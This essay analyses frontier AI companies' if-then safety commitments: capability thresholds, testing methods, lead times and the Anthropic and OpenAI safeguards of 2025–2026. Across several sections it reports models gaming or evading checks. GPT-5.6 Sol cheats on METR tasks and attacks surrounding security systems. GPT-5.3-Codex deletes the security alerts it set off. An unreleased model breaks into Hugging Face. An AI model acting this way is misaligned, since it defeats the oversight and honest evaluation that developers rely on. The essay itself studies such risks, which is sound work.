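Compute is easy to measure, and the European Union's AI Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But compute becomes a less reliable indicator of danger as training methods improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's illustration, training that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need fewer than 4 × 10²³ three years later, far below the Act's threshold. Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute only as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer examination.

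They consider a risk threshold the most principled choice. It might set a limit, in percentage points, on any increase in the likelihood that criminals will use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage. Other industries already set such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can check that figure against long records of part failures, but no comparable records exist for catastrophes caused with AI.

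Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to decide how much risk they would accept, use that decision to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. Starting from risk gives a company a reason for where it sets a threshold and makes it harder to rationalize accepting more danger later. But they don't want companies to rely on risk estimates alone, because the estimates are too unreliable and a company that had to stay under a fixed risk limit would have an incentive to produce low ones.

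The choice of capability threshold could depend heavily on a guess about how often novices will attempt an attack. Suppose society accepts at most one successful attack by an AI-assisted novice in a thousand years, or 0.001 a year. If novices make A serious attempts a year and each succeeds with probability s, there will be A × s successful attacks a year, so s must not exceed 0.001/A. With one attempt in a hundred years, A is 0.01 and s can be as high as 10 percent, the figure that Karnofsky offered for a substantial chance. With one attempt a year, s can be no higher than 0.1 percent. A 10 percent trigger therefore fits this limit only if attempts are extremely rare or something else stops most of them.

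The companies already combine the two approaches to some extent. Anthropic recommends that developers whose models reach one of its weapons triggers make a strong argument that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group reads separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then assesses the remaining risk. In both cases the capability determines when the company has to judge the risk.

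A capability trigger can also take effect before anyone has a model with the capability. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended its share prospectus in November 2026 to say that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research. Anthropic based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Its policy allows this, which makes sense because by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research behind it is already over. The drawback is that the decision rests on a forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, so outsiders cannot judge the forecast.

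### Knowing the danger but not the date

Supporters of if-then commitments can fairly claim that a capability trigger solves part of the information problem, because whoever writes it doesn't have to predict when the danger will arrive. But someone writing a trigger for biological weapons must already have thought of the possibility that AI might help a novice make one.

People can write triggers only for harms that someone has thought of, so triggers can help with what Collingridge called uncertainty but not with ignorance, in which some outcomes are missing from the list altogether. By 1925 leaded petrol was largely a case of uncertainty, because Henderson had already named the danger and the dispute was over whether it would happen. An official could have written a trigger for it, and even a badly placed one would have addressed the right danger. In 1908 nobody could have written a trigger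 for the ways cars would change social life.

Most of the triggers on Karnofsky's list deal with uncertainty. The one for AI research also partly deals with ignorance, because it measures how quickly new dangers might arrive without specifying all of them. It can give warning of a danger nobody has named, but it doesn't show which safeguards a developer should prepare. Karnofsky proposes preparing for a wide variety of risks, including some that seem remote, before a model reaches this trigger.

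He also observes that all the major efforts he knows of concentrate on the same four domains: chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, persuasion, and AI's ability to act without people. This agreement might suggest that the important dangers are already on the list, but it would be stronger evidence if the groups had worked separately. People who consult one another can easily overlook the same thing, and Karnofsky drew on conversations with company teams writing triggers, the American and British government institutes for AI safety, and specialists helping to design the tests.

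Developers who choose a capability too early can also set a trigger for something that poses little danger. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, would have required stronger safeguards for a model able to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had originally considered, did not justify those safeguards, and turned the trigger into a checkpoint for further testing. It said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats.

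A developer can name the right danger and still set the trigger at the wrong level. While OpenAI was testing an unreleased model in 2026, the model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had long had a cyber trigger, but it had not yet rated any model Critical. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had not been running its new monitoring on the model because it underestimated what the model could do. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, because the framework no longer suited the systems the company was building.

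### Harms that have no trigger

People searching for catastrophes are most likely to overlook harms that accumulate from small incidents. Ten million frauds of $1,000 each would cost $10 billion, about as much as NotPetya, though no single fraud would look like a disaster. Karnofsky expects banks to respond before fraud reaches such a scale, and he may well be right, because victims soon notice that their money is gone and banks have strong reasons to stop fraud.

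That reasoning doesn't apply to a harm whose cause is obscure. Society did not react to leaded petrol as Karnofsky expects banks to react, because for decades nobody could trace a child's illness to exhaust fumes. A similar harm from AI would not be on a list of catastrophic events, and it would also escape the ordinary correction that justifies keeping the list short.

Other harms depend on how people use AI. An employer might stop training junior staff because a model does their work, or a government office might rely on a model's recommendations until nobody there can check them. These harms could grow as more people came to depend on the model, even if the model itself stayed the same, so tests of its abilities would not reveal the change.

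A trigger can be based partly on how AI is used, as Anthropic's trigger for misaligned AI is when it includes reliance and access. But whoever writes the trigger still has to know which kind of use would be dangerous, and someone has to be able to observe it. Anthropic expects this trigger to matter first inside AI companies, where it can see how its own staff use its models, and only later in governments. It leaves many other social harms to its usage rules and its research on social effects, to keep the policy focused on catastrophes. That choice is reasonable for one document, but it allows a company to fully keep its if-then commitment while those other harms grow.

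Choosing broader capabilities as triggers may help cover harms that nobody has imagined. Karnofsky mentions general planning, coordination and the evasion of human oversight as possible triggers, since models that are good at these could carry out large operations with unpredictable results. But customers also want planning and coordination from a model that does long pieces of work for them, so a trigger broad enough to catch most surprises would also set off the response for many useful and harmless models. For harms that build up slowly or depend on how a model is used, the incident reporting that Casper and colleagues favour may do more good than another trigger, because it doesn't require anyone to name the harm first.

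### Safeguards against dangers nobody listed

The best reply to all this is that strong security for model weights would probably help even against unforeseen dangers. Karnofsky lists it among the responses to each of his six triggers. A company that secures its weights because it fears biological weapons also makes it harder for a hostile state to steal the model for cyberattacks, even if the company never considered that threat.

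Secure weights also help when a danger comes to light after release. As long as the developer has the only copy, it can add restrictions, retrain the model or withdraw it, but nobody can recall a stolen copy. Securing the weights therefore helps keep the technology easy to change, which is what Collingridge advised for people who cannot foresee what will go wrong.

It does nothing, however, about harms from ordinary customers using a model as intended, which include most of the slow and social harms described above. Filters that block dangerous requests don't extend easily to unknown dangers either, because somebody has to decide what they should block. For novel weapons, Anthropic plans to apply its existing protections to more uses, covering the most likely routes to such a weapon, but it can do that only for routes it has identified.

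Developers also choose the strength of their security with particular threats in mind. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its third level of security did not have to withstand sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. Its weapons scenario involved many people getting access to an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That reasoning may be sound for weapons, but the same security might be too weak against an unforeseen danger in which a single stolen copy could do great damage.

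The expected-cost calculation for if-then commitments gives a rough idea of what broad safeguards are worth. It assumed a 90 percent chance that someone had chosen the right trigger. If a quarter of the danger instead comes from threats with no trigger, the chance of having the right one is at most 75 percent. If detection, readiness and keeping the promise each have a 90 percent chance of success, overall reliability is then 0.75 × 0.9³, or about 0.55. That is less than the 0.60 at which the commitment has the same expected cost as acting early. If safeguards adopted for another danger stopped the harm in a third of the cases with no trigger, the 75 percent would rise to about 83 percent and overall reliability to 0.61.

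Both the quarter and the third are invented, and nobody can measure how much danger comes from unforeseen threats. The benefit also depends on timing, because a safeguard introduced only when the biological weapons trigger is reached doesn't protect against an unlisted danger that appears earlier. A developer could avoid this by securing its weights before any trigger requires it, but it would then pay for the security even if no danger ever came.

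## Detecting the trigger early enough to act

A commitment with the right trigger still fails if the developer finds out too late that a model has reached it. Testing and putting safeguards in place both take time, and the developer's next models keep improving meanwhile. A careful test that takes a year may therefore be less useful than a rough one that takes a week.

### From a model to a verdict

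Testers can't test most triggers directly, so they break the dangerous capability into skills and measure each one with a safer or simpler task, called a proxy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), the safety report for a coding model, shows this process for one trigger: the High level for cyberattacks, one step below Critical in OpenAI's framework. A model reaches High if it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable software flaws. OpenAI studied past incidents in which such attacks had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced ways to exploit software, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or escape notice.

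OpenAI chose a test for each skill. In professional-level "capture the flag" puzzles, the model has to break into a program or server and retrieve hidden text. To measure consistency, testers have it attack web applications with real flaws, without telling it what the flaws are. To test complete attacks, they have it attack 15 simulated computer networks. OpenAI acknowledges that the puzzles cover only isolated skills, that web applications are only one kind of target, and that the simulated networks are tidier and less well defended than real ones.

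For biological weapons, Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer suggests having a human expert stand in for a future model. Some novices would get the expert's advice over a chat program, and others would work without it. The transcripts would show which steps are hardest and when advice helps most, and testers could later put the same questions to a model. The experiment might also show whether remote advice is as dangerous as people fear.

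Testers have to draw out the model's best performance, because a model that fails may succeed with a different prompt, further training or better tools. OpenAI ran each puzzle 16 times and counted a simulated network as passed if the model succeeded in any of 16 attempts. It counted refusals to answer biology questions as successes, so that they would not make the model look less capable. Irregular, a security company that also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, restarted the model when it gave up. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies and finds that seven commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities and nine specify when or how often they will test.

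The last steps are to compare the results with a threshold and decide on a rating. OpenAI set a minimum result, which it calls a canary threshold, for each of its three cyber tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all three. It got through 12 of the 15 networks, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. But it solved none of the challenges in another of Irregular's tests, which required planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. OpenAI's safety advisory group and its leaders review such results alongside other evidence. OpenAI treats reaching the canary thresholds as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so it concluded only that it could not rule High out.

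### What a pass and a fail can prove

Failing a test that is easier than the real task is more informative than passing it, as with the biology questions that most testers used in 2024. A model that can't break into a single poorly defended server can't attack a well-defended company from start to finish, but many models could do the first and not the second.

Suppose testers think there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a dangerous capability. They give it an easier test, which models with the capability pass 95 percent of the time and models without it pass 60 percent of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the capability drops to 3 percent. If it passes, the chance rises only to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.48), or 28 percent. As models improve, more of those without the capability will pass. Once 95 percent of them do, neither result changes the original estimate, and the testers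 need a harder test.

We can infer that a model that fails the easy task will also fail the dangerous one only if the dangerous task requires the easy one. OpenAI based its three skills on attacks that people had carried out, and a model might reach the same result in another way. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard.

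The inference also requires the model to have performed as well as it can. Models may behave differently when they detect a test, so a poor score is less reassuring. A good score can also mislead if the answers were in the model's training data. OpenAI was worried about this after Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws.

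### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

Two studies of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model behind chatbots, from mid-2025 show how much the choice of test can matter. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 novices work on biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also did better than experts using the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

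*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to the harmless laboratory experiment that Karnofsky had described. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups: 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 could use only the internet. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks representing the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no protocols and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

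Four participants with models (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five without (6.6 percent). The models seemed to help more with parts of the work. Of the participants with models, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, participants with models were also more likely to get that far. Pooling the tasks after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

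The trial gives some reassurance about the models of mid-2025, but it was too small to settle the question. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the group with models to complete the central tasks. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. With four successes among 77 people, a standard confidence interval is about 2 to 13 percent. The trial therefore could not have shown whether the novices' chance of success was above Karnofsky's 10 percent, even if the three tasks had been all the work required.

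Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But 40 percent of those with access to a model never uploaded a photograph for it to examine, and more skilled users might have got better help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The ratios in the two studies measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Still, a developer relying only on the screen-based study would probably have thought the models were much closer to the trigger than the laboratory results suggest.

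Better evidence also came later. Hong and colleagues published on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after their first session. GPT-5 became available to participants about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. By publication, OpenAI had launched GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag puzzles rose from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Those puzzles don't directly measure ability in biology, and OpenAI found little difference between GPT-5.3-Codex and its predecessor on several biology tests. These figures don't show how a repeat of the trial with newer models would have turned out.

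A developer running its own trial would not have to wait for publication, but it would still need months of planning and recruitment, followed by weeks of laboratory work. By the time it had a result, it might already have replaced the model it tested.

### How much time a buffer gives

Developers can allow for slow tests by leaving a buffer, so that the response begins at a lower level of capability than the one at which serious harm becomes possible. How much time this gives them depends on the speed of progress. Suppose testers can measure the relevant capability on a scale, and it doubles every d months. If serious harm becomes possible at b times the level that sets off the response, then:

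lead time = d × log₂(b)

Here log₂(b) is the number of doublings needed to cross the buffer. The commitment works in time only if detecting the trigger and responding to it together take no longer than the lead time.

Suppose b is 4, so that two doublings separate the trigger from the danger, and that the developer needs three months to detect that a model has reached the trigger and six more to put its safeguards in place, or nine months in all. If capability doubles every seven months, the lead time is 14 months and the developer has five to spare. If it doubles every four months, the lead time is eight months and the safeguards are a month late.

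The formula assumes that capability rises smoothly, but it jumps with each new model. If each model is twice as capable as the last, the first one past the trigger may already be almost twice as capable as the trigger level. In the worst case, half the buffer is gone before testing begins. Even when capability doubles every seven months, the remaining lead time is then only seven months, which is too short for a nine-month response.

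Testing during training and repeated tests of the same model can catch some of these jumps. AISI found a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview stronger than the version it had tested before. The later version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks.

### How quickly models have approached the triggers

AISI has measured how fast AI models are improving at cyber tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and it has timed people on over a third of the tasks. It then calculates the length of task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes.

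In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted, but AISI did not know whether they marked a new trend. For METR's software tasks, which are broader than cyber tasks, AISI estimated a doubling every 4.2 months.

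The table applies these rates to the invented developer, which has a fourfold buffer and needs nine months to detect and respond.

| Doubling time | Lead time | Time to spare | Smallest sufficient buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 16 months | 7 months | 2.2 |
| 7 months (illustration) | 14 months | 5 months | 2.4 |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 9.4 months | 0.4 months | 3.8 |
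| 4 months (illustration) | 8 months | 1 month short | 4.8 |

A revised estimate would have cut a plan's apparent spare time from seven months in November to less than two weeks by February. The last column shows how much larger the buffer must be as progress speeds up. Halving the doubling time squares the required buffer, so it rises from about 2.2 at a doubling time of eight months to 4.8 at four. A larger buffer also triggers the response for weaker models, many of which may be harmless, so the extra time comes with more false alarms.

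AISI's figures could be too low or too high. To compare models over time, AISI limits each one to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The limit understates what models can do, because AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. But only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a task length.

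These doubling times measure growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, not danger. Nobody knows how many times longer those tasks would have to become before a model could help cause a catastrophe, so the value of b is a guess. AISI cautions that its results do not show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how well models would do against defended systems in the real world. If the danger depends on a single missing skill, models could acquire that skill suddenly or never, whatever happens to the average length of their tasks.

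OpenAI's ratings give a rougher measure that is closer to an actual trigger. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber capability on 5 February 2026 and first rated one Critical on 1 September, just under seven months later. If a developer had used High as its warning for Critical and needed nine months to prepare, it would have been about two months late. The true gap could have been longer or shorter, since OpenAI never established that the February model had reached High. OpenAI had also started preparing earlier, saying in December 2025 that it was already planning as though each new model might reach High.

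### When the measurement breaks down

METR measures a similar quantity for software, the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025, METR got a usable measurement of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk improvement on earlier ones.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried the same kind of test on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The test result depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

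| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | METR considers values this high unreliable |

METR did not regard any of these values as a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is about 18 months of progress, more than twice the lead time a fourfold buffer would provide. Even the interval for the lowest value covers three doublings, or a year.

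METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the aim is to measure honest software work. The choice is harder for dangerous capabilities, because finding an unintended way in is much of what an attacker does. In one of OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex found a key in a log, used it to delete the security alerts the model had set off, and then reached its target. OpenAI closed the gap and the model then failed, so the official result was a fail, although a real company might also have left a key in a log.

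METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR disclosed that its post needed OpenAI's approval before publication, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

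The conclusion may well be correct, but a trend is poor evidence against a sudden acceleration. AISI had reported a month earlier that two models had broken its trend for cyber tasks. A developer that falls back on the trend whenever its tests fail will be least prepared for the jumps a buffer is meant to cover.

### Acting on a capability that nobody can rule out

When results for GPT-5.3-Codex were inconclusive, OpenAI activated its safeguards for High cyber capability because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Companies including Anthropic had already taken the same precaution over biological weapons in 2025, in Anthropic's case with Claude Opus 4. By contrast, the Amazon policy that METR quotes calls for safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold.

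The gain in safety comes largely from saving time. In the example with a four-month doubling time, the developer needed nine months and had only eight. If it responded after two weeks of quick tests instead of spending three months trying to confirm the result, it would need six and a half months and would finish in time. Such savings are possible in practice. After a few days of evaluations, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that Astra might be Critical, more than three weeks before the company reached a firm conclusion.

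Precautionary activation can't be applied literally. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has a dangerous capability. If any remaining doubt triggered the response, every model would trigger it, including models far too weak to be dangerous. The trigger therefore depends on someone's judgement of how much doubt is enough, even though the written commitment may appear to describe a fact about the model.

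OpenAI's decision shows how fine that judgement can be. It had found GPT-5.2-Codex too inconsistent for a High rating. On the test OpenAI associates with consistency, that model scored 87 percent and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. The gap on the simulated networks was much larger and is a better reason for treating the two models differently.

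Outsiders may also mistake the precaution for a finding that the model has the capability. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). Anyone who later dates this capability to February 2026 will be relying on a decision OpenAI made while it was still uncertain.

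A developer can limit its discretion by stating in advance which scores it will treat as too high to ignore. OpenAI's canary thresholds do this to some extent, and METR reports that the AI developers xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. Outsiders can check a number more easily than a phrase such as "cannot rule out". But a numerical threshold can become a poor guide within months, as models learn to pass the test without acquiring the dangerous capability, and the developer must then use judgement to replace it. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while the science is still developing.

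On balance, precaution is the better default when a missed danger would be much worse than a false alarm and the safeguards are not too burdensome. OpenAI could readily adopt it in February 2026 because it had spent months building the safeguards it then switched on. Without them, treating the model as High would have meant holding it back, which would have given the company a strong reason to accept the remaining doubt.

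## Having the response ready when the trigger is reached

A developer may reach the trigger before it has built the safeguards it promised, unlike OpenAI in February 2026. It must then either hold the model back until it has built them or break its promise. Much of a commitment's value therefore depends on work the developer does before any model reaches the trigger.

### What has to exist beforehand

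The developer needs to describe the safeguards exactly enough that engineers can build them and other people can tell if they are missing. A promise of "strong security" is too vague for either purpose. It is better to promise to stop organised criminals from stealing a model's weights, because this specifies the attacker.

The developer also needs a standard for deciding whether the safeguards are good enough, which it can set more credibly before a model is waiting for release. It must be able to apply the safeguards wherever the model runs, including in training, testing and customer use. This takes staff, computing power and someone with the authority to stop work.

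The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lays out a procedure for preparing safeguards in advance. Staff list the ways a model could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and the minimum result it must achieve. They treat malicious users and misaligned models separately, because a filter on dangerous requests does not stop a model that acts without being asked. OpenAI's safety advisory group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company's leaders accept or reject its recommendation.

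*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique by ailabwatch, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify what level of assurance is required, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That seems a little harsh, because a company that has to write a report and have it reviewed can't simply ignore whether its safeguards are good enough. But one reviewer could accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of failure that another, reading the same report, would reject.

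Deciding which safeguards to build also uses up lead time. The hypothetical developer in the earlier calculation already knew which safeguards it needed, and when capability doubled every 4.7 months, it finished with less than two weeks to spare. If its staff first had to spend two months deciding what to build, they would finish about seven weeks late.

### Detailed plans for near levels, outlines for distant ones

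Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version effective 14 May, describes the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for a model that could significantly help novices make weapons. Before releasing such a model, Anthropic must map the likely kinds of misuse and build several layers of defence. It must have testers attack the system, and their results must show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from it. It must also find and repair jailbreaks quickly.

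The security half of ASL-3 requires Anthropic to protect its model weights from attackers including terrorists, organised criminals and corporate spies, but not from state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees for security and related work. It did not fix how many hours the attack testing should last or what would count as a pass. It said a principled pass mark would depend on factors such as how well it could monitor users and respond to jailbreaks.

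The policy gives far less detail about the next level of safeguards. Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 safeguards for a model that could substantially help a state weapons programme, and planned to describe them in a later update. It promised to describe the safeguards for each trigger before training or deploying any model that reached that trigger. OpenAI's framework likewise gives less detail about safeguards for its Critical level than for its High level.

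| Trigger | Response that the company had written down by May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: significant help for novices making weapons | ASL-3 safeguards, with criteria for both deployment and security |
| Anthropic: substantial help for state weapons programmes | ASL-4 safeguards, with details to follow |
| Anthropic: dramatic acceleration of AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case that the company has dealt with misalignment |
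| OpenAI: High cyber capability | Security controls, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI: Critical capability in any category | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |

Anthropic (2026) explained the gap when it announced the third version of its policy in February 2026. It had found it hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away, so it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above "largely undefined" and hoped to fill in the details later. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. By 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. Safeguards designed for a chat window would have done little to control a model that writes and runs its own programs.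 The information problem therefore affects the response as well as the trigger.

Some of the safeguards may be beyond any single company, however much time it has. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on protecting model weights from top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND considered that level of security "currently not possible" and expected it to require help from the national security community. Anthropic decided against defining its higher levels so that they were easy to meet, because it thought this would defeat their purpose. Instead, in the same revision that withdrew its pledge to pause, it separated what it would do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry.

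OpenAI's entry for Critical does at least set a default, which is that development stops if nobody works out the safeguards in time. The company therefore bears the cost of being unprepared and has a reason to prepare. But a halt of unknown length costs far more than switching on a finished safeguard, and in the expected-cost calculation, a costly enough response left even a perfectly reliable commitment no better than acting early. A developer facing that cost will also be tempted to decide that it has specified enough of the safeguards, and OpenAI itself writes the standard for ending the halt.

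### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the trigger for helping novices make weapons. Its policy required it to treat a model as having passed a trigger unless it could show that the model was comfortably below it. Anthropic also had to confirm that Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. If the model had needed it, Anthropic would not have had the response ready, because it had not worked out what ASL-4 required.

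Most of the response was ready. Anthropic had described ASL-3 in detail in its first policy, twenty months earlier. To meet the deployment standard, it had developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build them, and that it implemented ASL-3 at a reasonable cost.

If the safeguards were not ready, the policy allowed Anthropic to use quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw a model that lacked the deployment safeguards and delete the weights of one that it could not secure. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until its security reached ASL-3, and it promised to rehearse such a pause.

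But Anthropic changed the standard shortly before having to meet it. The 14 May version, which still described all of Anthropic's models as needing only ASL-2, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights. Anthropic defined these insiders as people who have standing access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, which makes them the employees who could steal the weights most easily. ASL-3 security still had to protect against insiders without such access.

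Anthropic had reasons for the exclusion, and the timing does not prove that it would have failed a stricter standard. But when a company changes a standard in the month it must be met, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the company strengthened its safeguards enough or lowered the standard to fit them.

Conditions were also favourable. ASL-3 was the next level up, so Anthropic could picture the models it would apply to, and it had most of two years to prepare. The classifiers targeted a narrow range of material, which let the company keep its promise and still sell the model.

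### Astra, from August to September 2026

OpenAI had much less written down when it needed a response for Astra. Its April 2025 framework was still in force, and OpenAI linked to it in its announcement of 1 September.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. It introduced stricter isolation, better protection of the weights, and monitoring wherever Astra worked as an agent, including in training and tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these requirements and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

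Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* that these steps followed the framework's rules. They did follow the rule requiring extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, since OpenAI introduced several. But the framework also calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI only slowed Astra down.

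OpenAI could reply that the halt applies only to models it has found to be Critical, and it had not yet made that finding. This is a fair reading of the text, but less cautious than the one OpenAI adopted in February, when it applied its High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex without a firm finding. OpenAI could also reply that the new security requirements were the missing standard, in which case the halt ended the day it began. OpenAI compared its approach to June 2025, when it strengthened its safeguards as its models neared High in biology, but the framework already listed what High required at that time.

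On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model improves by earning rewards for its attempts at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many Astra jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems.

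OpenAI also said that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. In April 2025 it had expected to do this before any of its models reached Critical, but it announced the revision eleven days after it could no longer rule out that one had. OpenAI did not break its word, since this was an expectation and not a promise, but it had to design its Critical safeguards when it already had a model that might need them.

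The post of 18 August contains the kind of detail that a written Critical standard could have included. OpenAI's monitoring system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

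On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. It said the new requirements were in place. The framework allows development to continue if the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. But OpenAI restarted the run four days before it formally rated Astra Critical, and it had not published a revised framework. Outsiders therefore had no Critical standard to compare the safeguards against.

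On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical and, in the same announcement, declared its safeguards sufficient for release. The framework allows this because Critical and High models must pass the same test for release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems to get around very hard tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did.

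These are large improvements, but 91.5 percent is hard to interpret because the announcement does not give the minimum refusal rate that Astra had to reach, although under the framework staff are supposed to set one for each safeguard. Suppose each jailbreak attempt is independent and has an 8.5 percent chance of getting past Astra's refusals. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 percent. OpenAI has other layers of defence, including classifiers. If a classifier stopped 95 percent of the attempts that got past the refusals, the chance would fall to about 4 percent. The 95 percent is invented, and real attackers learn from their failures while OpenAI learns to spot them, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A reviewer would need to know how the layers perform together and what level of attacker success OpenAI had decided to tolerate.

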